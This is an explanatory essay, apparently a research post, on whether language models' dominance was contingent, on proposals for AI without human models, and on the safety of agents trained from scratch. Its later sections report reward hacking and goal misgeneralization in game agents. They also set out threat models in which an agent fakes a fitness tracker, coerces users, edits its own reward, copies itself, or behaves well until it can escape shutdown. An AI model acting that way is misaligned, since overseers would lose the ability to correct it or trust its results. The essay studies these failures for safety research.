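By late 2026, nearly all the leading general-purpose systems started from human text. That alone doesn't show how easily things could have gone another way. An event is contingent if a small change beforehand, such as a different decision at one laboratory, would have prevented or delayed it. Arguments about whether this shift was contingent often run three questions together:

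- Could language models have come later than they did?
- Could learning from scratch have produced a general agent first?
- Could learning from scratch have kept up if it had received the same funding?

The answers may differ. GPT-3 could have arrived several years late, for example, and still have been ahead of every agent trained from scratch.

### What people expected before GPT-3

In 2020 it was reasonable to expect general AI to come from agents in simulated worlds. Ngo worried that such worlds would be hard to design, but in his essay *Multi-agent safety* he called this route "fairly plausible". He imagined agents competing for virtual food. To gather more, they might work out the physics of their world, form coalitions and invent ways to communicate. Researchers would care about these skills rather than the food. A little more training would then prepare the agents for useful jobs,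 much as a few years of learning prepare people for work their ancestors never did.

Ngo was right that training would have a long, broad stage followed by a more specific one, but the broad stage turned out to be predicting text. He noted in the same essay that GPT-3 fit this pattern more closely than any other AI system at the time. Later in 2020, he still thought an agent trained to follow instructions in a simulated world might learn to plan well enough to adapt quickly to real jobs.

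In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written mainly in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern contrasted the expectations of DeepMind and OpenAI. On Gwern's reading, DeepMind held a weak scaling hypothesis and expected to find separate algorithms for abilities such as memory and exploration, using the brain as a guide, and then to scale up each one. Gwern thought this plan would take another decade or two. OpenAI held the strong version, that a simple network will develop sophisticated abilities by itself if it is large enough and trains on enough varied problems.

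The strong hypothesis does not favour text over games. OpenAI had applied it to Dota 2 before GPT-3, and Gwern cited OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and MuZero as evidence for it. Gwern also wondered whether GPT-3 would start a race to build a MuZero-like agent that learned thousands of tasks, with a far larger model at its core, pretrained on text, video and robot data. In a note added in 2025, Gwern judged that this had roughly happened. That judgement is fair for the pretraining and for the RL on tasks such as coding, but it overstates the resemblance to MuZero, since language models plan mostly by writing out their reasoning.

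### Whether language models could have come later

In Gwern's account, the timing depended on very few people. The transformer had existed since 2017, the web was already large, and Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which Google could easily have paid. But other laboratories lacked the conviction that a much bigger model would be worth it. Google Brain preferred work that might soon improve a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind had secure funding and no need to stake everything on one idea. OpenAI had less to lose because it could not beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

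By 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern had found no rival close to its size. No other model that uses all its weights on every token had passed Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. But five months is a short time to plan, train and publish such a model, so the lack of announcements doesn't prove that nobody was building one.

In a follow-up in May 2022, Gwern reported that several organisations had made their own versions of GPT-3, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scale. This is weaker evidence than is often assumed that the laboratories would have converged on language models without GPT-3, because they had all seen it work. Gwern's original essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built.

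Karpathy said that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because progress depended on better ideas. After the GPT-3 paper, he knew exactly what to do with one. He had been at OpenAI in its early years, so if he needed the paper to see how to use more computing power, other researchers probably did too.

Forum writers disagreed about how long the delay would have been without OpenAI. Some took Gwern's account of the other laboratories at face value and concluded that much larger models would have been years away. Others replied that models were already growing without OpenAI and computing was getting cheaper, so no company would have ignored the benefits of larger models for long.

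By a rough calculation, the disagreement is over a delay of between about one and a half and three years. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG in February 2020. If the other laboratories had doubled the size of their largest model every year from then on, they would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in mid-2023, or in late 2021 if they had quadrupled it every year.

Falling costs also limit how long a lack of conviction could have held the field back. If the cost of training GPT-3 had halved every year, it would have dropped from $5 million to about $160,000 in five years, and many more groups could have tried it. The deep learning boom had itself started on inexpensive hardware. It is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a graduate student trained in 2012 on two graphics cards with a list price of about $500 each.

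If the transformer had been invented later, the shift to language models would probably also have been delayed, but not prevented. Gwern thinks older recurrent networks would probably have worked, at greater expense. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* similarly argues that without the transformer, researchers might have trained recurrent networks or state-space models on the same web pages. As evidence, the essay describes a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it matched BERT, an early transformer, on the same data.

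That team had a transformer's score to aim for, and BERT was far smaller than GPT-3. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt depends on access to earlier text, so the substitute might also have needed a way to look up stored memories, as recurrent networks did in AdA's tests.

Internal records from before May 2020 could largely settle how much OpenAI's decision sped up the shift. If Google, DeepMind or Microsoft had already approved a language model with around 100 billion parameters, the decision brought the shift forward by months. If none of them had planned a similar model, Gwern's account looks right, and without OpenAI's decision the shift could have come years later.

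### Whether there was enough text

One condition for the shift was outside anyone's control. Hassabis has pointed out that the internet might have proved too small to teach a model much about the world. Gwern had a similar doubt before GPT-3, and explained it by describing what a model gains at each stage of learning to predict text:

| What the model has learned | Bits needed per character |
|---|---|
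| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter and space is | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words belong together | under 3 |
| Sentences that mostly make sense | about 2 |
| Passages that briefly sound human | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

The early gains are large and easy, while the skills people associate with intelligence account for very little of the total gain. For example, a model that always uses the right pronoun for a character called Janelle has an average error less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses between "he" and "she". Remembering that somebody died ten sentences ago lowers the error by far less.

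Gwern agreed that a perfect predictor of text would logically have to reason, but for years did not find text prediction a convincing plan for reaching general AI. Reasoning might have improved predictions so little that learning it would take more text than exists, or a network many orders of magnitude too large to build. As far as Gwern knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively when the useful abilities would appear.

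GPT-3 used only about a thousandth of the public text available. If the same abilities had required a million times as much text, the whole internet would have supplied only a thousandth of what was needed. Laboratories might then have kept building simulated worlds because they had no better source of experience.

The shift depended partly on when the web grew, which was a historical accident. If cheap parallel computing had arrived in the early 1990s, researchers would have had games and simulators but very little digital text, and learning from scratch could have gone decades without competition from language models.

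### Whether learning from scratch could have come first

Three years before GPT-3, AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch using a comparable amount of computation, so language models did not win only because they got the resources first.

However, AlphaGo Zero's designers only wanted it to win at Go. No laboratory used that much computation to train an agent across a wide range of worlds, and XLand appeared a year after GPT-3.

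A laboratory could have tried a larger version of XLand sooner, because the transformer was available and researchers already had reasons to think that variety would help. Gwern pointed to experiments with ProcGen and a similar game, CoinRun, in which agents trained on hundreds of generated levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher, had concluded that a system with memory would learn how to learn if it was trained with RL on a series of related tasks, and said that "in a sense, you can't avoid this happening."

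The best case for contingency seems to be that if DeepMind had put AlphaStar's computing budget into generated worlds in 2018, it might have had an agent that could pick up unfamiliar games quickly before OpenAI had GPT-3. Such an agent would still have lacked knowledge of invoices and contracts, which it could not have learned from any simulator of the time. So learning from scratch might have been the first route to fast learning in games and physical puzzles, but probably not to an agent that can do most of the work people do.

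Researchers could still run the missing experiment. They would give an agent GPT-3's amount of computation and the methods known in 2019, train it in many kinds of generated world without any text or human recordings, and test it outside those worlds, for instance on the private ARC-AGI-3 games with the usual limit on actions. If the agent did well, learning from scratch could have produced a broadly capable learner first. A single failure would be weaker evidence against this, because the worlds might have been badly designed. Failures by several teams using different world generators would be much stronger evidence.

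### Whether equal funding would have kept it level

Path dependence means that an early lead makes further work on the leading approach easier, so it stays ahead even if a rival was just as good to begin with. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, showed how computer hardware can have this effect. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

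Her main example is the neural network, which looked like a failure for about three decades until suitable hardware arrived. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

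Once an idea succeeds, chip designers start to build for it. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, and a chip is only profitable if people still need it more than three years later. Designers therefore favour models that already have customers, which makes unusual ideas slower and more expensive to test. For example, capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication.

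Hooker did not compare self-play with language models, and her argument doesn't clearly favour either. AlphaZero trained on Google's specialised chips, and AdA is a transformer, so learning from scratch also benefited from hardware built for neural networks. More recent complaints about lock-in concern the choice of network. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which generates a passage by repeatedly refining it instead of writing it token by token. Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer, told a conference that the field had become dangerously narrow despite record investment, VentureBeat reported. Even if both concerns are justified, they are not evidence about whether a network should learn from text or from reward.

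Hardware did put agents at one disadvantage, though it looks temporary. A model in pretraining can process a whole passage at once because the text already exists, whereas an agent has to act and wait for the result before it acts again. But language models also produce their answers one token at a time during RL, so laboratories now have strong reasons to speed up step-by-step computation. Researchers have also built simulators that run on graphics chips, such as XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix.

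Money probably mattered more. Gwern described OpenAI's plan as a cycle in which impressive results would attract funding for more computation, which would produce better results. OpenAI had no patron like Google, so it had set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Language models gave it something to sell, and after ChatGPT the cycle attracted far more talent and computing power than any game-playing agent could. Even a much better XLand agent would have had no customers. Hooker describes the same problem with the neural network chips of the 1980s and 1990s, which were not viable without a consumer market.

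This revenue wasn't simply luck, though. People paid for language models because the models had already learned something about their work from text. The market may have magnified this advantage of pretraining, but the advantage existed first.

Freethink's essay offers another reason to doubt that an even split would have been enough. It attributes each of the four main advances behind today's language models to a new source of data: a large collection of labelled images, the web, human ratings and automatic checkers. The underlying methods had existed since the 1990s or earlier. If the essay is right, extra money for RL algorithms would have achieved little without a new source of useful experience. The data also has to cover the work the system will do. Self-play, which isn't on the list, gave AlphaZero as much data as it could use but no ability beyond its games.

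Equal funding would probably have produced much better agents for games and robot control, since AdA was still improving when its training ended. It seems less likely that such agents would have kept up with language models in programming or office work, where people have already written down much of what a beginner needs to know.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The effect of funding is easier to measure. A laboratory could train agents from scratch on a series of budgets, each ten times the last, and test them on tasks outside their training worlds. Suppose language models gain 20 percentage points on those tasks with every tenfold increase in spending. Equal funding would have kept the gap from growing if the agents also gain 20 points. If they gain only 2, a hundred times the money would have added 4 points.

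Ineffable Intelligence is the first company with the money to attempt to build a general agent without pretraining. A success would show that learning from scratch can produce such an agent. It would not show that the approach could have kept pace with language models in the years after GPT-3, because the company has faster chips than DeepMind had in 2021 and newer algorithms such as DiscoRL.

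## Learning from scratch as a source of AI without models of humans

Some AI safety researchers hoped that learning from scratch would succeed because an agent that had never met people or read their writing might become very good at science and engineering while knowing almost nothing about how people think. They thought this ignorance could make the agent safer. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this case in 2019 in *Thoughts on Human Models*.

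### Why ignorance of people might help

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish between what people would want after careful reflection and what they approve of when they inspect a result. Ratings and choices record approval, so an AI system that learns from them ends up modeling approval. If the system then optimizes strongly for what this model predicts people will approve of, it may find results that look good to people but aren't.

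Their main example is a general AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data about imaginary cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the system knows nothing about people, it can't have tailored the designs to impress them, so the fact that the designs look good is evidence that they are good. That evidence is much weaker if the system has a detailed model of its examiners.

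Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and examiners approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve 45 good and 5 bad, so 90% of approved designs are good. If the system learns what examiners like and 80% of its bad designs pass, they approve 45 good designs and 40 bad ones. Then only about 53% of approved designs are good, compared with 50% of all designs.

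Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit, and compare it to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They admit that the problem remains without human models, because developers who reject bad-looking designs and keep adjusting the system will eventually favour versions that fool them. But this selection happens only when the developers change the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for approval throughout its own search.

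They also worried about software bugs. If a bug reverses the sign of a system's objective, a system trained to solve puzzles will do badly at them, while one trained to satisfy human preferences may pursue what people most dislike. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while fine-tuning GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. A coding error reversed the reward, and because the people rating the text had been told to give sexually explicit passages very low scores, the model learned to write only such passages. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

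Another concern was manipulation, since a system that understands people can predict their mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". One reader thought this sounded like magical thinking, because a simple program that predicts which crimes detectives will solve is not close to one that plans the perfect crime. The objection works for simple predictors, but a general system that chooses its own actions could use the same knowledge to predict people or to manipulate them.

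The remaining reasons are more speculative. Other parties could threaten a system that cares about human values to extort something from it. A very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. And a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought this added only a little risk.

### STEM AI

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a rough training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal activity, to check that this activity did not represent anything outside the model's sandbox.

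AlphaZero made AI without models of humans look practical, because it needed neither human games nor human judges. A participant in a later discussion pointed out that a computer with unlimited power could solve Go by brute force, so the task needs no human judgement and learning only makes it feasible with limited computing power. Garrabrant hoped that some problems in physics and mathematics could take the same form. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that AI could do some scientific work without modelling people, and gave AlphaFold as an example.

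Hubinger thought a STEM AI could bring enormous economic benefits, for instance by curing major diseases, but he also listed serious weaknesses. A model that reasons only about its sandbox might still design another model that reasons about the outside world. A STEM AI also couldn't help align later systems with human wishes, because its safety would depend on never reasoning about those wishes. It might therefore speed up the development of technology needed for more dangerous AI without making that AI any safer. Hubinger suggested using it on problems that might help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain in software, but he was unsure this would work.

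### What a useful system has to know

Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded that a system without human models would be hard to use well. Someone would have to turn each vague human need into an exact task, and the owners of even a perfect theorem prover wouldn't learn from it how to make the future go well. A transit system serves people, so its specification contains facts about them. Modelling people might also be the best way to perform well.

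Shah strengthened the objection in a comment on the essay. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. If there were a million possible behaviours, 20 bits would pick out one. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few of those bits. The most useful system will be the one that obtains and correctly interprets the most bits, and such a system would understand people very well. Limiting what a system knows about people therefore limits how useful it can be.

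Shah next argued that if a laboratory builds a safer but less useful system, its rivals can build the more useful one. The plan would then work only if governments coordinate strongly, or if one group gets far enough ahead to stop everyone else. That group's AI would have to help it do so without being able to predict how human society would react.

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question in February 2021, and human oversight became central to their discussion. Shah initially argued that a system's knowledge of people depends mainly on its task, so a system that solves physics problems needs to know little about people, even if they train it. Garrabrant replied that the training matters too, because under most safety plans people judge how a system reasons as well as whether its answer is right, and those judgements contain a lot of information about the people making them.

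Shah accepted this. Using deliberately made-up figures, he guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add perhaps 1% in a sales or marketing system. They also discussed removing that feedback from debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Shah said the result would be like AlphaZero, and neither was enthusiastic about it as a safety method.

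DeepSeek later faced the same tension. Training R1 on human-style examples made its reasoning easier to read than R1-Zero's, but it also taught the model more about what people find clear.

### The replies

Garrabrant's best reply was an argument he had not yet worked out when the essay appeared. If developers can look inside a system only roughly, they may be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but it will be much harder to tell whether a system models people to help them or to deceive them. Developers therefore have the best chance of seeing a violation if the ban covers all human modelling.

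This argument depends on how good transparency tools are. The wider ban would be unnecessary if they could reliably detect deception, and unenforceable if they couldn't even recognise thoughts about people. Shah was more optimistic about oversight than Garrabrant, which explains much of their disagreement.

Other readers defended the plan as a way to make the first general AI easier to handle. They argued that its developers would be short of time and experience, and would need to remove only enough traces of humanity to avoid particular dangers such as deception. One reader warned that a system under pressure to model people less might still model them in ways that were harder to detect.

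Another reader pointed out the value of safety measures that fail for different reasons. If three measures each work 60% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one works 94% of the time. If they always fail together, the figure stays at 60%. Work on AI without models of humans could therefore be worthwhile even for someone who expects it to fail.

Garrabrant thought it plausible, but did not claim it was likely, that AI could do powerful scientific work without models of humans, that this would be safer, and that it would be enough to avert disaster. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three claims and thought plans based on human oversight were at least a hundred times more likely to work. He did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, a shift that requires no new theory.

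### Self-play and other minds

AlphaZero models an opponent, although both sides used it as an example of a system that doesn't model people. Its search considers the opponent's possible replies and uses the same network to propose moves for both players, so in effect it treats the opponent as choosing moves the way it does.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested agents trained by self-play in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. The agents worked very well with copies of themselves. With a partner that imitated human play, they did much worse than agents designed for that partner, and tests with real people showed the same pattern less strongly. Agents that expect a partner to be optimal, or like themselves, can settle on habits that people don't understand or follow.

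The self-play agents had therefore learned to work with another player, but not with a human. A newer study of the same game, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), looks for such partner models directly. Its agent predicts the next state of the kitchen, and the researchers use this to infer what the agent predicts its partner will do. If the partner is about to put an onion in the pot, the agent can't fully predict the next state without predicting that action.

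The same reasoning applies to XLand, whose designers listed theory of mind among the skills its games call for. Stooke and colleagues point out that, from one player's point of view, the other players' actions are part of how the world changes. An agent that predicts its world well must therefore predict them too. Their agent seems to have learned something cruder. It sought out other players to see what they were doing, but it removed a player who held an object it needed, regardless of what that player intended.

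An agent trained without human data may still model other minds. If it has learned to anticipate many kinds of opponent, it might need only a little contact with people to anticipate them too. Garrabrant was worried by systems reasoning about agents in general, though less than by systems reasoning about humans, and didn't know whether a very powerful system could avoid reasoning about agents. Single-player tasks suit STEM AI better. AlphaTensor, for example, has no opponent to predict when it searches for ways to multiply matrices.

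### A plan without a supplier

In 2019, researchers who wanted AI without models of humans could hope that the leading laboratories would build most of it. DeepMind was already training agents by self-play and would soon try training them in generated worlds. Safety researchers would have needed to influence the choice of tasks and add checks, but not to fund a separate route to general AI.

The shift to language models ended that, because predicting what people write teaches a network a good deal about how they think. Shah had told Garrabrant that learning from people how to reason would be far easier than rediscovering reasoning through a process like evolution. Shah has been right so far, even in mathematics, where a STEM AI should have had its best chance.

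This strengthens the objection about competition. A laboratory that wanted a general STEM AI today would have to give up the most successful known method while its rivals kept using it. Ineffable Intelligence is trying to do without pretraining, but its aim is to go beyond human knowledge, not to keep its system from learning about people.

Narrow scientific systems still fit the original proposal. For general systems, researchers have been testing two partial substitutes: removing chosen topics from the training text and beginning training on data that no person wrote.

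### Removing topics from the text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train language models that knew little about medicine but were otherwise normal. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. The models either were not trained to predict those tokens or, in a stricter version, never saw them.

In the stricter version, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30. Filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The method also worked better on larger models.

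Medicine, however, is a fairly distinct topic, while almost all text reveals something about people. A physics paper shows how its author reasons and what the author expects readers to find convincing. Even small leaks matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. Filtering out psychology, advertising and private conversations could make a model worse at manipulation, but a filter could hardly remove all traces of human thought without removing almost all the text.

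Ignorance produced by filtering can also be undone. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that later training on the removed data easily restored the missing ability. A system that kept learning while it worked with people would collect the missing data by itself.

Laboratories also have a reason to filter their training data less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training benefit even from text that looks poor, so that with enough computation "the best data filter is no data filter". This finding is about filtering by quality, not by topic, but it suggests that discarding a large share of human writing would make models worse.

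Adding text may also work better than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI, then asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. Other language models wrote the added documents, which made up about 1% of the training text and covered only the first group of scenarios below.

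| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by added documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out 9.3% of the pretraining documents helped, but adding the stories helped much more. A multiple-choice test is a limited measure of how a model would act. Still, if developers can improve a model's behaviour by giving it more text about good conduct, they have less reason to keep information from it.

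### Pretraining on data that nobody wrote

The other substitute changes what a model learns first. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, suspected that text is useful for pretraining more because of its structure than its meaning, so they generated structured data without meaning. They used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to their neighbours. Each grid was 12 × 12 with ten possible states per cell, and a small network with random weights generated a new rule for each sequence of grids. To predict the next grid, the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids, much as GPT-3 inferred a task from the examples in its prompt.

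After training on 164 million tokens of automata data, the models trained on ordinary text. They reached the same quality of prediction up to 1.6 times faster than models that started with text, and ended with up to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Training on the automata data first even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of human text. Gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

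Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with small models and text in three languages. After the best warm-ups, a model needed about 60% of the usual number of tokens to predict text equally well. But its scores on language tests did not reliably improve, and a warm-up on English Wikipedia worked much better than any substitute. The two results may differ because Veitsman and colleagues had little training text, so extra text was valuable, whereas the models in the other study were later trained on billions of tokens anyway.

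Some of this "non-language" data also came from people. The best warm-ups included piano music and artificial grammars whose rules Veitsman and colleagues took from a collection of analysed English sentences. Simple cellular automata, which contain no such human material, helped less.

In both studies, the models still learned mostly from human text. Lee and colleagues trained their largest model on 98 billion tokens of it, about 600 times the amount of automata data, so it would have learned about people in the usual way. They hope eventually to do all the pretraining on generated data and then use a small, carefully chosen collection of text to teach the model meaning. If that text were mostly mathematics and code, and RL with a proof checker followed, the result would be fairly close to Hubinger's STEM AI. Lee and colleagues found that their warm-up helped models learn from mathematics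 and code, but they have not tested how little human text would be enough.

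## Whether agents trained from scratch would be safer

Hubinger's STEM AI was meant to stay in its sandbox, but Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab hope to build general agents. At least at first, such an agent would be less able to deceive or manipulate people because it would know little about them.

The same ignorance has drawbacks. A language model told to clear a desk has learned enough about people from text to leave the passport alone. An agent trained from scratch lacks that knowledge, and its owner can't warn it because they share no language. It learns what matters only from its reward, so if it is rewarded for an empty desk, it will throw the passport away unless a designer thought of passports beforehand.

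### Reward exploits and misplaced goals

Agents trained from scratch in games have often earned reward in ways their designers didn't want. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to keep hitting them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

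Agents can exploit the simulator as well as the score. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, hiders learned to lock away the ramps that seekers used to climb into the hiders' shelters. The seekers then learned to ride a box to the shelter, because the simulated physics let them drag a box while standing on it. OpenAI's researchers hadn't known that their game allowed this.

Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past hazards to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so the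 agent had no way to learn which one mattered. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake and not just as a means of opening chests.

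Designers could fix all these failures because they saw them. The dispute over general agents is largely about whether that would remain true.

### Silver and Sutton's safety claims

In their essay on learning from experience, Silver and Sutton concede that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene. They also expect agents that move away from human ways of thinking to be harder to interpret. R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read even though the model had been pretrained on human text.

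But they think learning from experience could also make AI safer. An agent that keeps learning can adjust when a machine breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, while a fixed system may carry on as before. Most importantly, the agent could notice when its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and change it.

The reward function could also change. Their example is the thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources. In their version, signs of human concern would prompt a change to the reward function long before then. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone exploits a loophole, and accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

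This safeguard requires the agent to learn about humans. People can express distress with a scream or a curt "fine", and telling a satisfied user from a resigned one requires a fairly good model of humans, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. A pretrained language model already has one, but an agent trained from scratch would have to build it from people's reactions, and would presumably upset many of them while it learned. Once it could recognise distress, it would also be better able to stop people from showing it.

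Finally, Silver and Sutton claim that the need for physical experiments may slow down AI that improves itself, because real experience takes time. A drug trial, for example, can't finish overnight. This limit would apply to Oak Lab's agents in the real world, but less to Ineffable's, which would learn in a simulation that can run as fast as its computers allow.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on RL agents of this kind, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents will probably overtake language models. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argued that Silver and Sutton's safety plan would produce an agent with "callous indifference" to whether people live or die.

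His argument begins with the reward. If an agent's reward for improving a user's fitness depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, it can force the user to report satisfaction. An agent with five years to raise someone's Spanish exam results might steal money to hire tutors, or threaten the examiner.

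Silver and Sutton's answer is to let feedback adjust the weights on different measurements. A small example shows what this can and can't do. Suppose the reward is

$$r = w\times\frac{\text{steps}}{1000} + \text{hours of sleep} - 5\times\text{complaints}$$

and the user sleeps for seven hours whatever the agent does. Honest coaching produces 8,000 steps, while the paint shaker produces 40,000.

| Plan | Reward if $w=1$ | Reward if $w=0.1$ |
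|---|---|---|
| Coach the user honestly | 15 | 7.8 |
| Shake the tracker, and the user complains once | 42 | 6 |
| Shake the tracker, and the user never finds out | 47 | 11 |

At first, cheating gets more reward than honest coaching, even if the user complains. After feedback has lowered $w$ to 0.1, honest coaching gets more reward than cheating that the user notices, but cheating that the user doesn't notice still gets the most. Byrnes argues more generally that having many possible rewards to choose from doesn't help if a capable agent could exploit every one of them. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributes part of the difficulty to programmers writing these reward functions in code rather than ordinary language.

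He then adds the problem seen in CoinRun. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by a learned estimate of value, which may differ from the real reward in situations the agent hasn't encountered. Similarly, a person may refuse an addictive drug because they expect to regret it, although their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the reward. An AI agent might likewise change its own reward function or copy itself to another computer, and by then it would be too late for the reward to correct its estimate.

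Developers normally handle such problems by watching what an agent does, switching it off and changing the training. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time and to produce profitable products. It would fail once an agent could plan to avoid being switched off, for example by behaving well until it had a copy elsewhere.

Byrnes doesn't expect the agent to be kind anyway. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody objects, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Understanding what people want doesn't give it a reason to help them either, just as a hunter can understand an animal without sparing it. Most people care about others and want to fit in, which he attributes to innate social drives. Language models get something similar from pretraining, because in learning to predict what a person would write,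 they also learn to write it. An agent trained from scratch would have neither the innate drives nor the pretraining.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the argument to any superintelligent AI (ASI). Byrnes notes that an AI able to found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. He sees only two workable explanations for its success. Either it imitates people who can do such things, or it uses consequentialism, by which he means searching for whatever actions bring about a desired outcome. Imitation brings human restraint with it, but he thinks it can't take AI far beyond what people know. He thinks consequentialism can, but that it would be ruthless unless somebody works out how to prevent that.

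### Objections and replies

One reader suggested that developers will have to solve reward exploits anyway, because an agent that cheats is not much use. Byrnes agreed that ordinary debugging should fix the lying and cheating seen in the language models of early 2025, since developers can detect and penalise both. He is concerned instead about agents that can hide such behaviour.

Another critic thought the agent was more likely to learn some odd stand-in for reward than to aim at reward itself, and that this stand-in would go wrong in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun agent, for example, headed for the end of the level even when this earned it nothing. If that is typical, Byrnes's picture of an agent that forces people to praise it may be wrong in detail, but a powerful agent with an arbitrary goal could still be dangerous.

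Others proposed testing each plan inside the agent's learned model of the world and rejecting any that leads to harm. This would be easy for MuZero in a board game. Byrnes replied that a general agent's model might contain millions of unlabelled concepts and change several times a second, so nobody could tell which imagined future contained a disaster. Better interpretability tools would weaken this objection, and experiments seem more likely than argument to settle whether the proposal would work.

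Giving agents shorter-term goals is another possible remedy. An agent that only has to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little to gain from acquiring money or power. DeepMind researchers have studied a related method called MONA, which is meant to prevent long-term strategies that people can't understand. But Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue goals over months or years, and Byrnes thinks general AI will probably need such goals too. Making an agent safer this way would therefore mean giving up part of what learning from experience is supposed to offer.

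The most serious disagreement is about whether imitation and ruthless consequentialism are the only options. Commenters on the 2026 post pointed out that people learn from surprises, which is neither, and interpret new experiences using values they already hold. A language model might do the same if its developers kept training its character while it learned. One commenter thought this would more likely than not produce "nice AIs".

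Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. He asked whether they could build new sciences, as humanity did. They would need some test to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argued that over the centuries this test would come to outweigh everything they had learned from people.

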